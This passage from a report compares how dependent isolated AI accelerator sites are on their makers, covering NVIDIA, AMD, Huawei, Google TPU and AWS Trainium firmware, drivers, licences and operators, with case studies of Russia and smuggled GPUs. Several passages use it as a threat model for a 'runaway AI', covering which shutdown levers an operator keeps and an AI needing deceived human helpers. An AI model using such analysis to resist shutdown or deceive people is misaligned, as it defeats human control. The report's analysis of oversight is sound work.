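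An isolated site that stores ROCm's source code can repair faults that NVIDIA's customers can't. When NVIDIA fixed the cuBLAS errors that could give wrong results, its customers needed new compiled libraries. If someone corrected a similar error in ROCm, the site's staff could copy the correction into their source code and rebuild the library. They would still need to hear about the correction and have an engineer who understands GPU code.

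AMD's firmware is closed, like NVIDIA's. Phoronix's *AMD GFX9.4.4 CDNA Firmware Published, More GFX950 Changes Point To Being MI350* lists some of the firmware files for one Instinct generation. These files run the chip's security processor, power management and data-copying units. The security processor checks the other firmware before loading it, so a site can't install its own version.

AMD's firmware is easier to obtain than NVIDIA's. In June 2025, AMD added files for its new MI350X and MI355X GPUs to the public collection of Linux firmware, according to the Linux blog Portal Linux Ferramentas (2025). The collection's rules require that anyone may redistribute every file without paying royalties (linux-firmware, *Repository of firmware blobs for use with the Linux kernel*). An AMD site that lost its copies could get them from any mirror of the collection, but a B200 site can't count on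 that.

AMD supplies the start-up firmware in the GPU's flash memory separately. For the MI350P, it publishes a package that administrators download and install themselves. The release notes list only Ubuntu 24 as supported, so a site that uses another version of Linux should keep a bootable Ubuntu 24 disk with the update tool on it.

#### Links without a switch

An eight-GPU Instinct server has no counterpart to the NVSwitch. Each GPU has a direct link to each of the other seven, which makes

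8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 links

on the board. The driver and the GPUs' own firmware set these links up while the driver loads. The site has no Fabric Manager to install, no Subnet Manager, and no version of either to match with the driver.

Two Instinct GPUs have only one link between them, a seventh of each GPU's total, while two B200s can use all their links to exchange data with each other. But if a link breaks, the other 27 on the Instinct board still work, and no single chip on the board can disconnect all eight GPUs the way a failed NVSwitch probably would. Staff should still test what their software does when a link is missing, since a program written for all 28 may not start.

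AMD's larger memory also helps a server tolerate GPU failures. An MI350X has 288 gigabytes, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 865 gigabytes, would fit in four GPUs if vLLM can read the same compressed format on AMD's chips. A server could then lose half its GPUs and still run the model.

Larger AMD systems may not be this simple. AMD has announced Helios, a rack that connects 72 newer GPUs through switches. Software has to configure those switches, so Helios buyers will probably depend on fabric software much as buyers of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks do.

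ROCm doesn't use a licence server. In 2025 AMD also published the source code of its driver for sharing an Instinct GPU among virtual machines. NVIDIA's customers need a vGPU licence to share a GPU this way.

### Huawei Ascend

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs. Their equivalent of CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), which Huawei kept largely closed until 2025. In August that year it promised to open CANN. The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) describes the promise as a response to developers who had struggled with Huawei's tools and documentation.

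Huawei set a late-September deadline for publishing all of CANN's operators, the ready-made routines for steps such as matrix multiplication. It set a December deadline for the core components, including the Ascend C programming language and MindIE, its software for running finished models.

In a press release the following February, Huawei (2026) claimed to have "fully open-sourced" CANN. The release listed operator libraries, acceleration libraries, graph computing and programming languages, but not the compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions for the chip. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026) reports that Huawei opened the foundation of its compiler later, with a presentation in August. The February claim was therefore exaggerated, and some of the compiler may still be closed.

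A frozen site can manage despite that, because its staff can fix an operator and rebuild it with the compiler binary they already have. Only a bug in the compiler itself could block them, and they could often rewrite the operator to avoid it.

#### The driver and the firmware

Huawei first published the source code of its driver in December 2025. The project's page, CANN's *driver*, describes three parts: a kernel driver, a library through which programs reach the chip, and an interface for managing the cards. NVIDIA's open modules cover only the first of these. Huawei's kernel code also has a layer that adapts it to different versions of Linux, which staff would have to edit if a new kernel broke the driver.

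Huawei uses GPLv2 for this code, as NVIDIA does for its open modules, along with a licence Huawei wrote itself. A buyer's lawyers should read Huawei's own licence before the engineers build on the code.

The published code also includes a "device-side image verification tool". The name suggests that an Ascend chip checks the software it loads, as a B200 does. Huawei almost certainly holds the signing key, though the project's page doesn't explain how the check works. If both are true, Ascend users depend on Huawei for firmware as other buyers depend on NVIDIA or AMD.

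Larger Ascend systems depend more on Huawei. CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips through switches, and the site needs Huawei's software to manage that network. In 2025 Huawei published specifications for UnifiedBus, its newer link technology. Other companies could in principle use them to write compatible software, but they would need years to match Huawei's knowledge of its own switches.

No part of the published driver appears to need a licence that expires. The driver includes the code that divides an Ascend chip's computing power among several users, so if Huawei added a licence check to that code, a customer could delete the check and rebuild the driver. Rebuilding the driver would not remove a check inside the firmware.

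#### Who could maintain it

Huawei has set up a technical steering committee for CANN and offers internships and rewards to outside contributors, but its own engineers will probably still write most of the code for years. Large Chinese technology companies and state laboratories have many engineers who already work on Ascend, so they could maintain a frozen version without Huawei's engineers. A small organisation outside China would struggle to find people with that experience.

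A Chinese army also faces a smaller risk of a cut-off, because its supplier is in the same country and answers to the same government. An American embargo could make new chips scarce, but it couldn't stop Huawei from signing firmware. A foreign government that wanted Huawei to withdraw support from a site with a runaway AI would therefore have to persuade Huawei or Beijing.

### Google's TPUs

For about a decade Google offered its accelerators, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), to outsiders only through its cloud. vLLM's guide to TPUs still starts with a Google Cloud project that has a TPU "quota", Google's permission to use a certain number of chips. A customer who rents TPUs needs Google's consent for every new machine and loses everything at once if Google closes the account.

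TPUs now also run in other companies' data centres. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that Google would sell complete systems and that the AI company Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. Google's parent company began delivering TPU systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, 2026). The head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, has since announced agreements to supply them through Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI (Haranas, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, 2026).

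Anthropic and other customers buy TPU systems for their own data centres, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. A third route, according to the same article, is a cloud company that Google is setting up with the investment firm Blackstone.

#### Who runs the TPUs that Google sells

Google doesn't seem to run Anthropic's TPUs itself. The Information reports that Google discussed hosting TPUs with smaller cloud companies, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, but the talks mostly failed. Google then chose Fluidstack, a data-centre start-up, to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic. According to Lockwood, who publishes notes on AI infrastructure, Fluidstack installs and operates the chips, networks and storage, while Anthropic runs its own programs on them. He puts a question mark after Fluidstack's role, so this division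 of work is plausible but unconfirmed.

If Lockwood is right, these TPUs count as sold, but the operator would still need Google for repairs and updates. Neither company has published the terms. A contract could give Google remote access for maintenance or forbid the operator from making changes, and either would matter a great deal to an army.

#### What a buyer gets

Kurian described a TPU system as "a combination of hardware, system software, compilers, the whole thing", including the optical network. The top layer of this software is open. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai, Google's chief executive, lists vLLM, PyTorch and Google's own JAX among the programs that work on TPUs. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a "rapid externalization" of the TPU software, meaning that Google is making it usable outside the company.

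These programs run on top of libtpu, a library that Google distributes only in compiled form. It translates models into instructions for the TPU and controls the chip while they run. The sample output in Google Cloud's *使用 tpu-info CLI 監控*, a guide to Google's monitoring tool, lists each chip under "vfio", a general-purpose Linux driver that hands a device over to an ordinary program. Linux on those machines therefore needs no special TPU driver, and the site depends on libtpu to do that job.

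At a frozen site, a new Linux kernel is less likely to break anything, and the monitoring tool should work offline because it reads its measurements from libtpu on the machine itself. But the site couldn't repair an error in libtpu, whereas AMD and Huawei publish most of the code that does the same job.

Google also has to supply the software for the links between chips. TPUs connect directly to their neighbours in a grid. In the largest systems, optical switches use tiny mirrors to join blocks of 64 chips into bigger grids, and a control program sets the mirrors for each arrangement. Outsiders have written no substitute for that program. A buyer with a few servers may never need it, but a buyer with thousands of chips should ask for a copy that runs on site, with instructions.

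#### Google's air-gapped cloud

Armies that want to run Google's software offline can buy a different product, the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. This small copy of Google's cloud runs on the customer's premises with no connection to Google or the internet, and staff carry in the updates.

Google announced in April 2025 that its Gemini models would run on this product, using NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rather than its own TPUs. The customer therefore depended on NVIDIA for the firmware and on Google for the software above it. The sale of TPU systems a year later doesn't change this by itself, because a TPU system in a connected data centre is a separate product from an air-gapped cloud. An army that wants TPUs in an air-gapped room would need Google to promise that the system can start and run there.

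### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes an accelerator called Trainium. Until recently AWS turned down requests to buy the chips, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon explores selling Trainium AI chips*. AWS does install them in customers' data centres, through a service called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides the building and power, and AWS provides and manages the rest.

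AWS (2025) promised customers "complete separation and operating independence" when it launched the service. According to its later FAQ, however, only AWS personnel may operate the equipment, and customers use it through the console of a "parent Region", one of the groups of data centres that make up Amazon's cloud. AWS's promise means that no other customer shares the machines, but the site still needs AWS to run.

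#### What would happen if the link failed

AWS doesn't explain in these answers what happens when an AI Factory loses its connection to the Region. The design suggests a sequence:

1. **Running models continue.** Training and inference (running a finished model) take place inside the building unless the customer chooses otherwise, so a model that is already working should keep answering requests.
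2. **Some permissions may run out.** Programs on AWS normally use temporary credentials that last a few hours. If the replacements come from the Region, a program could lose access to its stored files on the same day, though not to weights already in memory.
3. **New work can't start.** The console and the programming interfaces that start machines belong to the Region. Without them, a server that lost power might stay off.

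AWS Outposts, an older service that also puts Amazon's servers in customers' buildings, works much like this. Virtual machines that are already running keep running if the connection is lost, but customers can't use the normal commands to start new ones.

Some customers might connect an AI Factory to one of the AWS Regions for classified US government work, which have no internet connection. That would protect the site from the internet, but not from a dispute with AWS.

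AWS also says its Nitro security design prevents its staff from logging in to the servers or reading the customer's memory. This protects the customer's secrets but doesn't keep the site running, since AWS can stop a virtual machine without reading its contents.

#### Trainium for sale

Amazon plans to start selling Trainium for customers' own data centres in late 2027, at first as complete systems, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The company's chief executive confirmed the plan on its earnings call of 29 October 2026 (date from EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers*, 2026). Xie, Ahmad and Chu expect Trainium3 to be the first generation on sale (*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, 2026).

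Amazon's engineers are already testing Trainium chips in buildings that AWS didn't design and with other companies' network equipment, because the chips have always been run by AWS's own staff and software. Each buyer will have to take over jobs that customers never saw, such as installing firmware and configuring NeuronLink, which connects the chips. The next generation, due in the second half of 2027, will connect up to 1,152 chips this way, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

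Running a new model on Trainium has also taken help from Amazon. TechSpot reports that the start-up Reactor moved one of its models to the chip in a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. AWS publishes part of Neuron, its software for Trainium, as open source, so a site cut off from Amazon might manage alone if it had good engineers, but more slowly.

An isolated buyer could avoid much of that work by running a model that already suits the chip. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion weights. 智东西 says Amazon designed it together with a new version of Trainium3.

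### Why the operator matters most

AWS AI Factories can also contain NVIDIA's B200, the same GPU as in the reference machine. An army could have two B200 servers in one building, one that it bought and one that AWS runs. The GPUs in both need the same signed firmware. If the army lost contact with every supplier and the power then failed, its own server would restart from the files on its disk. The AWS server might not, because the army has neither the passwords nor the software that starts it.

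For an isolated site, whether the maker sells an accelerator or operates it matters more than whether the maker is AMD, Huawei or NVIDIA. Losing the operator could matter on the first day after the cut-off, while open libraries help when somebody finds an error or wants a newer model, perhaps months or years later.

A buyer can own a machine under a purchase contract and still rely on the maker's engineers to start it. To check for this before accepting delivery, the buyer's staff can disconnect the site from outside networks, turn off every server and network switch, and restart everything using only their own passwords and stored files. If they have to call the maker for help, the maker partly operates the accelerator, regardless of how the contract describes it.

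A maker's control over the sites it operates would make a runaway AI easier to stop. On a site run by AWS, the AI would probably control only the customer's virtual machines, while AWS controlled the hardware underneath and had staff who could enter the building. AWS could end the virtual machines from the Region, or its staff could pull out the power cords if the AI had blocked the connection. Google and Amazon give up much of this control over each system they sell, so selling systems for customers' data centres makes their chips more useful to armies and harder for the makers to stop.

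| Accelerator | Who can write the firmware? | Can others rebuild the driver and libraries? | What sets up the links? | What must the site renew? | Who runs it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200, sold | NVIDIA | Kernel modules only | Fabric Manager and the Subnet Manager | Nothing, unless it uses vGPU | The buyer |
| AMD Instinct, sold | AMD | Yes, almost all | The driver and firmware, in eight-GPU servers | Nothing | The buyer |
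| Huawei Ascend, sold | Almost certainly Huawei | Mostly, though perhaps not all of the compiler | Huawei's software | Apparently nothing | The buyer |
| Google TPU, rented | Google | No, because libtpu is closed | Google | Its cloud account | Google |
| Google TPU, sold | Google | No, because libtpu is closed | Google's software | Depends on unpublished contracts | The buyer or a contractor |
| Amazon Trainium in an AI Factory | Amazon | In part | Amazon | Its AWS account and the link to the parent Region | Amazon |
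| Amazon Trainium, on sale from late 2027 | Amazon | In part | Amazon's software | Not yet announced | Probably the buyer |

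## What has happened to sites that run without their supplier?

Some sites run without a connection to their supplier because their owners planned it. Others lost their supplier through sanctions, or never had one because they bought smuggled chips.

Sites that planned their isolation and sites that were forced into it both publish little about the experience. Armies don't describe their classified computer rooms, and companies that rent out GPUs have good reason to tell customers that all is well. Evidence on planned isolation comes mostly from manuals, which show that a procedure exists, while evidence on forced isolation comes mostly from short news reports and advertisements.

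### Installing a cluster from disks

NVIDIA sells Mission Control, a software suite that includes the cluster manager Base Command Manager, to customers who run large clusters. NVIDIA states in the suite's installation guide that most Mission Control sites are air-gapped, and tells installers to assume this unless they have confirmed that the site can reach the company's download servers.

That is a looser meaning of "air-gapped" than an intelligence agency would use. NVIDIA's *Pre-Deployment Checklist* requires installers to test their remote access to the cluster before they travel, whether through a VPN, an intermediate computer or a "crash cart" (a trolley with a screen and keyboard). A cluster may have no route out to the internet and still be reachable from outside through a VPN.

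The guides are still good evidence that a large cluster can run without the internet. According to NVIDIA's *Installation Overview*, the cluster needs no outbound connection during or after an air-gapped installation. The guides are weaker evidence of how long a site can run without new files, because NVIDIA wrote them for customers who will bring in more later.

An air-gapped installation begins on a computer with internet access. NVIDIA's *Air-Gapped Installations* describes the process for the operating system of a DGX server. Staff copy whole package repositories from NVIDIA and from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, onto a USB disk. The copy can take up to 250 gigabytes. They then attach the disk to the air-gapped server and change the addresses in a few settings files so that Linux looks for packages on the disk. The usual update commands then work as they would online.

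This method can't upgrade a server to a new major release of its operating system, such as from DGX OS 6 to DGX OS 7. For that, staff have to carry in a complete installation image and reinstall the system.

NVIDIA's example settings mark some repositories for cleaning, which makes the copying program prepare a script that deletes packages the online repository no longer lists. If staff at a site that reuses its disk ran this script, they could lose an old driver or Fabric Manager package that they might later need to go back to.

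Containers need a different tool. NVIDIA's *Downloading NMC Artifacts with nmc-airgap and Helper Scripts* describes a program that reads a list of files, downloads them and puts them in one folder. The Mission Control component that diagnoses faulty hardware needs about 130 gigabytes by itself. Downloading it and loading it at the other end can each take more than an hour. NVIDIA recommends running the download on a machine with the same version of Linux as the cluster, because a different version can produce conflicting packages.

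The tool downloads only the containers on its list. According to NVIDIA's *Known limitations (NMC 2.3)*, it doesn't search the installation recipes for other containers they refer to, so someone has to add those to the list.

After the disk arrives, the tool recalculates each file's checksum and compares it with the value recorded in the folder. This catches files damaged on the way, but a careful attacker could alter a file and its recorded checksum together, so a cautious site would bring the list of checksums in separately.

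Staff then copy the containers into the site's own registry, using commands from NVIDIA's *Importing Artifacts into the Air-Gapped Environment*, and configure the servers to use that registry instead of NVIDIA's. The site has to build the registry beforehand because Mission Control doesn't create one.

NVIDIA ships firmware for the DGX B200 as a single archive. The April 2025 release worked with DGX OS 7.0.2 and anything newer, according to NVIDIA's *Version 25.04.1*. For the March and July 2026 releases, NVIDIA lists only one version of DGX OS 7 each, 7.4.0 and 7.5.0 respectively. A site that wants a firmware fix may therefore have to update its operating system at the same time to keep a combination that NVIDIA supports.

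Staff also load a vGPU licence file into the site's own licence server, and the cluster manager needs a separate licence file. NVIDIA generates each UFM licence file for the network address of one machine. If that machine failed after a cut-off, the stored file probably wouldn't work on a spare unless the site had already obtained a second licence for the spare.

### What still needs an account outside

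A site disconnected from the network can still depend on accounts with NVIDIA. NVIDIA says customers have no right to support beyond the standard hardware warranty unless they buy a contract. Any support contract also gives them access to the company's support portal, where they can get drivers, firmware and other software and arrange to return broken parts.

| What the site needs | Where it comes from | What the site needs to get it |
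|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver and CUDA packages | NVIDIA's public repositories | No login in NVIDIA's example |
| Firmware for a DGX server | NVIDIA's support portal | A support contract |
| GPU firmware for a Dell server | Dell's support website | A search by GPU model |
| Mission Control containers | NVIDIA's online catalogue, NGC | A subscription and an access key |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | NVIDIA's Product Information Database | The right NVIDIA licences |
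| vGPU drivers | NVIDIA's Licensing Portal | A vGPU purchase or a trial |
| Base Command Manager | Its download site and the Licensing Portal | A product key and a licence file |

Even the tool for collecting firmware files requires a subscription, according to its page in NVIDIA's catalogue. A site whose contract lapsed could therefore lose its source of firmware while still on good terms with NVIDIA.

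Where an owner gets firmware depends on the type of server. In *Looking for NVIDIA DGX A100 System Firmware Update utility*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, someone with A100 GPUs in a Dell server asks whether they need an enterprise account to get firmware. Someone replies that the support portal is the source for a DGX A100, NVIDIA's own server. Dell offers H100 firmware on its own support pages. The owner of the reference machine, an HGX server, would likewise get firmware from the server's builder, and would need NVIDIA's portal less than a DGX owner would.

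A DGX contract also covers repairs. NVIDIA offers remote help, engineers who replace parts on site, and replacements sent before the customer returns the broken part. Remote help is of little use in a sealed room, and the engineers need permission to enter. An isolated site can store years' worth of files, but it needs trained staff and spare hardware to replace these services.

### How often updates go in

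NVIDIA's guides to isolated installation don't set an update schedule, and operators rarely reveal theirs. The best available clue is how often NVIDIA releases updates. The first three firmware releases for the DGX B200 have version numbers from February, April and June 2025, and the March and July 2026 releases are four months apart. A site that wanted every release would need a delivery every two to four months. Many isolated sites probably update less often, since each update requires security checks and interrupts service.

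Postponing upgrades makes them harder, because NVIDIA writes its Mission Control upgrade guides for one step at a time. For B200 systems, separate guides cover the moves from release 2.0 to 2.1, 2.1 to 2.2, and 2.2 to 2.3. A site that skipped two releases would have to do three upgrades in a row, and would probably need the files for the releases in between. If it lost its supplier before getting those files, it might have the newest release but no supported way to install it.

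### What NVIDIA withdrew from Russia

Russia is the best-known case of a country losing NVIDIA as a supplier. NVIDIA stopped all sales there, including data-centre products, in March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the latest tech titan to suspend its Russia business*. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia suspends all sales to Russia, joining AMD and Intel* points out that this went further than American sanctions required, since they covered only some of these products.

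In mid-2022, NVIDIA also stopped selling and renewing licences for Grid, an older name for vGPU, to Russian companies (Andreikovets, *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*). In October it announced that it was closing its Russian office and ending all activity in the country, according to Silicon UK. Russia accounted for only about 2% of NVIDIA's sales that year (Kholodnova, *The technology company "Nvidia" has finally left Russia*).

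These dates come from NVIDIA's own statements and its quarterly report, and are reliable. The effects inside Russian data centres are much harder to establish.

#### Driver downloads

NVIDIA seems to have left driver downloads available in Russia and Belarus when it stopped selling there in 2022. The downloads worked until 23 October 2024, when users in both countries suddenly couldn't get graphics drivers from NVIDIA's website or through its own application.

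Users in Russia could still download driver updates through a VPN, which made them appear to be in another country, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* (2024). A day later the downloads worked again without a VPN. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributes the failure to a firewall on NVIDIA's website and presumes it was a technical error.

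The reports agree on the outage and the recovery. The cause is a guess, since NVIDIA hadn't commented. Whatever the cause, the episode is good evidence that blocking a country's internet addresses does little to stop people there from getting public files. A VPN wouldn't have given access to the support portal, because customers also need an account there.

#### Licences

The founder of Loudplay, a Russian company that streams games from NVIDIA servers, said that a server with two cards could serve eight players at once with vGPU, but only two if the licences ended. This is presumably because each player would then need a whole card.

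The founder was describing a loss that would occur as each licence expired. NVIDIA left existing licences in place, according to Tech Beastz's *Sberbank and Yandex may start having problems.Nvidia's reason* (2022), a blog post that relays an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

The same post contains the only direct statements from the operators of large Russian AI machines. Yandex, an internet company, said its supercomputer "continues to operate in standard mode". MTS, a telephone company, expected no effect. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, declined to comment.

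This evidence is weak because the post is an anonymous copy of someone else's reporting, the companies sell computing services and wouldn't want to alarm their customers, and they spoke at about the time of NVIDIA's decision, before much could have expired. Their answers are still believable, because a supercomputer normally runs its jobs without vGPU. TOP500, the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists Sberbank's two machines as NVIDIA DGX systems from 2019 and 2021, and MTS's as a DGX A100 from 2021. Those entries record the machines' speed when they joined the list, so they don't show whether the machines were still running in 2023.

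The Russian company Cloud4Y advertises slices of NVIDIA GPUs under the Grid name from about 24 euros a month on its *Cloud vGPU* page. The page is undated, but it also offers the RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022, after NVIDIA had stopped renewing Russian licences. This suggests that NVIDIA's withdrawal didn't end GPU sharing in Russia. Cloud4Y may have had licences with years left to run, bought them through another country, or bypassed the licence check.

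Existing installations may have been the easiest to keep running. NVIDIA retired its previous vGPU licence server in 2023 and withdrew the downloads, but it says that servers customers had already installed still work in a "read-only mode". This first-hand account is evidence that a licence service can keep working after the maker's support ends, provided the maker hasn't given the licences an early end date.

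#### New chips and repairs

In a 2025 sales presentation on the Russian website RDCA, a cloud provider advertises the H100, the H200 and the RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell card. All three went on sale after NVIDIA had stopped selling to Russia. This is fair evidence that at least some GPUs start and do useful work in a country where their maker offers no sales or service, as the design of the start-up check would suggest. The presentation doesn't show how often the cards fail.

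Supply to Russia became slow and expensive. Leave Russia, a project that tracks foreign companies' withdrawals, lists an October 2024 report that Russia was obtaining NVIDIA and AMD chips in Dell servers from India. Shilov writes in *Russian government to issue grants enabling companies and researchers to rent supercomputers* that smuggling thousands of processors is hard and costly, and that it was unclear how Russia would get the new supercomputers it had planned.

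Smaller companies seem to have suffered more than large ones. According to a study from MGIMO, a Moscow university, small and medium-sized firms had limited ability to order new equipment or maintenance, and many that had run their own computers moved to Russian cloud providers. The study covers computing in general and does not count failed GPUs. It suggests that firms without a large technical staff had more trouble with spare parts and repairs than with software.

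### Diverted GPUs in China

The owners of smuggled GPUs in China never had a contract with NVIDIA. In March 2026, two American senators called for a halt to NVIDIA GPU exports after an indictment over the smuggling of Supermicro servers. NVIDIA responded that it "does not provide any service or support for such systems", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

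NVIDIA's statement is reliable evidence of its policy but not of how the machines perform, since NVIDIA has an interest in making smuggled servers sound like a bad purchase. Buyers would presumably stop paying for them if most didn't work, but continued sales don't show how many break down after a year.

Judging by where NVIDIA puts its files, owners of smuggled servers can probably still download ordinary drivers and CUDA packages, which are openly published. Firmware is harder to get, especially for a DGX server, which needs the support portal. To get the fix for the B200's 60-day fault, for example, an owner would have to find someone with access to the portal, perhaps the company abroad that first bought the servers. A broken GPU board is the worst problem, because the owner can't return it to NVIDIA and has to get a replacement through the same smuggling route as the original.

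### Withdrawals of other products

Like NVIDIA, Intel stopped doing business in Russia after the invasion. It also blocked downloads of its drivers and software, apparently going further than NVIDIA. By January 2023 Intel had reportedly allowed the downloads again, and Microsoft had done the same with its own downloads and updates (Alcorn, 2023, in *Russia*). The comparison is close because Intel's processors run many AI servers and also depend on software from their maker. But the evidence comes from Russian media reports about access to files and doesn't cover what happened to the computers that went without them. The block also lasted less than a year.

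Subscribers to GeForce Now, NVIDIA's game-streaming service, used GPUs in data centres they didn't control. When the service closed in Russia in 2023, subscribers there lost access completely and got refunds for the remaining time, according to TechSpot's *GeForce Now exits Russia over quality concerns*. Customers in Belarus, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan lost access too. Sanctions were probably only part of the reason, since cloud gaming also wasn't very popular.

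After NVIDIA left Russia, companies that had bought its hardware could go on using it, but GeForce Now's subscribers lost the service because they didn't own the hardware it ran on. The closure of GeForce Now there is well documented because a company that closes a public service has to tell its customers. It is a good guide to what would happen to someone who rents TPUs from Google or has AWS run an AI Factory in their building, but a poor one for the owner of a B200 server.

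### What none of these cases tested

None of these cases involves an isolated site that has lost its supplier. The isolated sites in NVIDIA's guides can still renew a contract and bring in more software on disk. Russian and Chinese owners lost NVIDIA's help but kept internet access, so they could find drivers, open-source software and advice from people with the same fault. A site with neither supplier support nor internet access would be worse off than any of them.

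NVIDIA also didn't try to disable machines it had already sold. It refused new business and let existing licences run, so Russia's experience doesn't show what would happen if a maker sent out a harmful update or revoked a licence early.

The cases contain little about how hardware holds up over time. A useful record would list every GPU, switch and power supply that failed at one site over several years, what the staff did about each failure, and how long the spares lasted. The Russian companies' statements cover a few weeks, and NVIDIA's manuals describe a newly installed site. Neither mentions an NVSwitch failure, which would probably stop a whole B200 server.

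People also did all the work of getting round the withdrawals. They set up VPNs, found sellers in India and moved their programs to other companies' computers. An AI system that had taken over a site could set up VPNs and move programs over a network, but it would need human helpers, willing or deceived, to receive and fit a replacement board.
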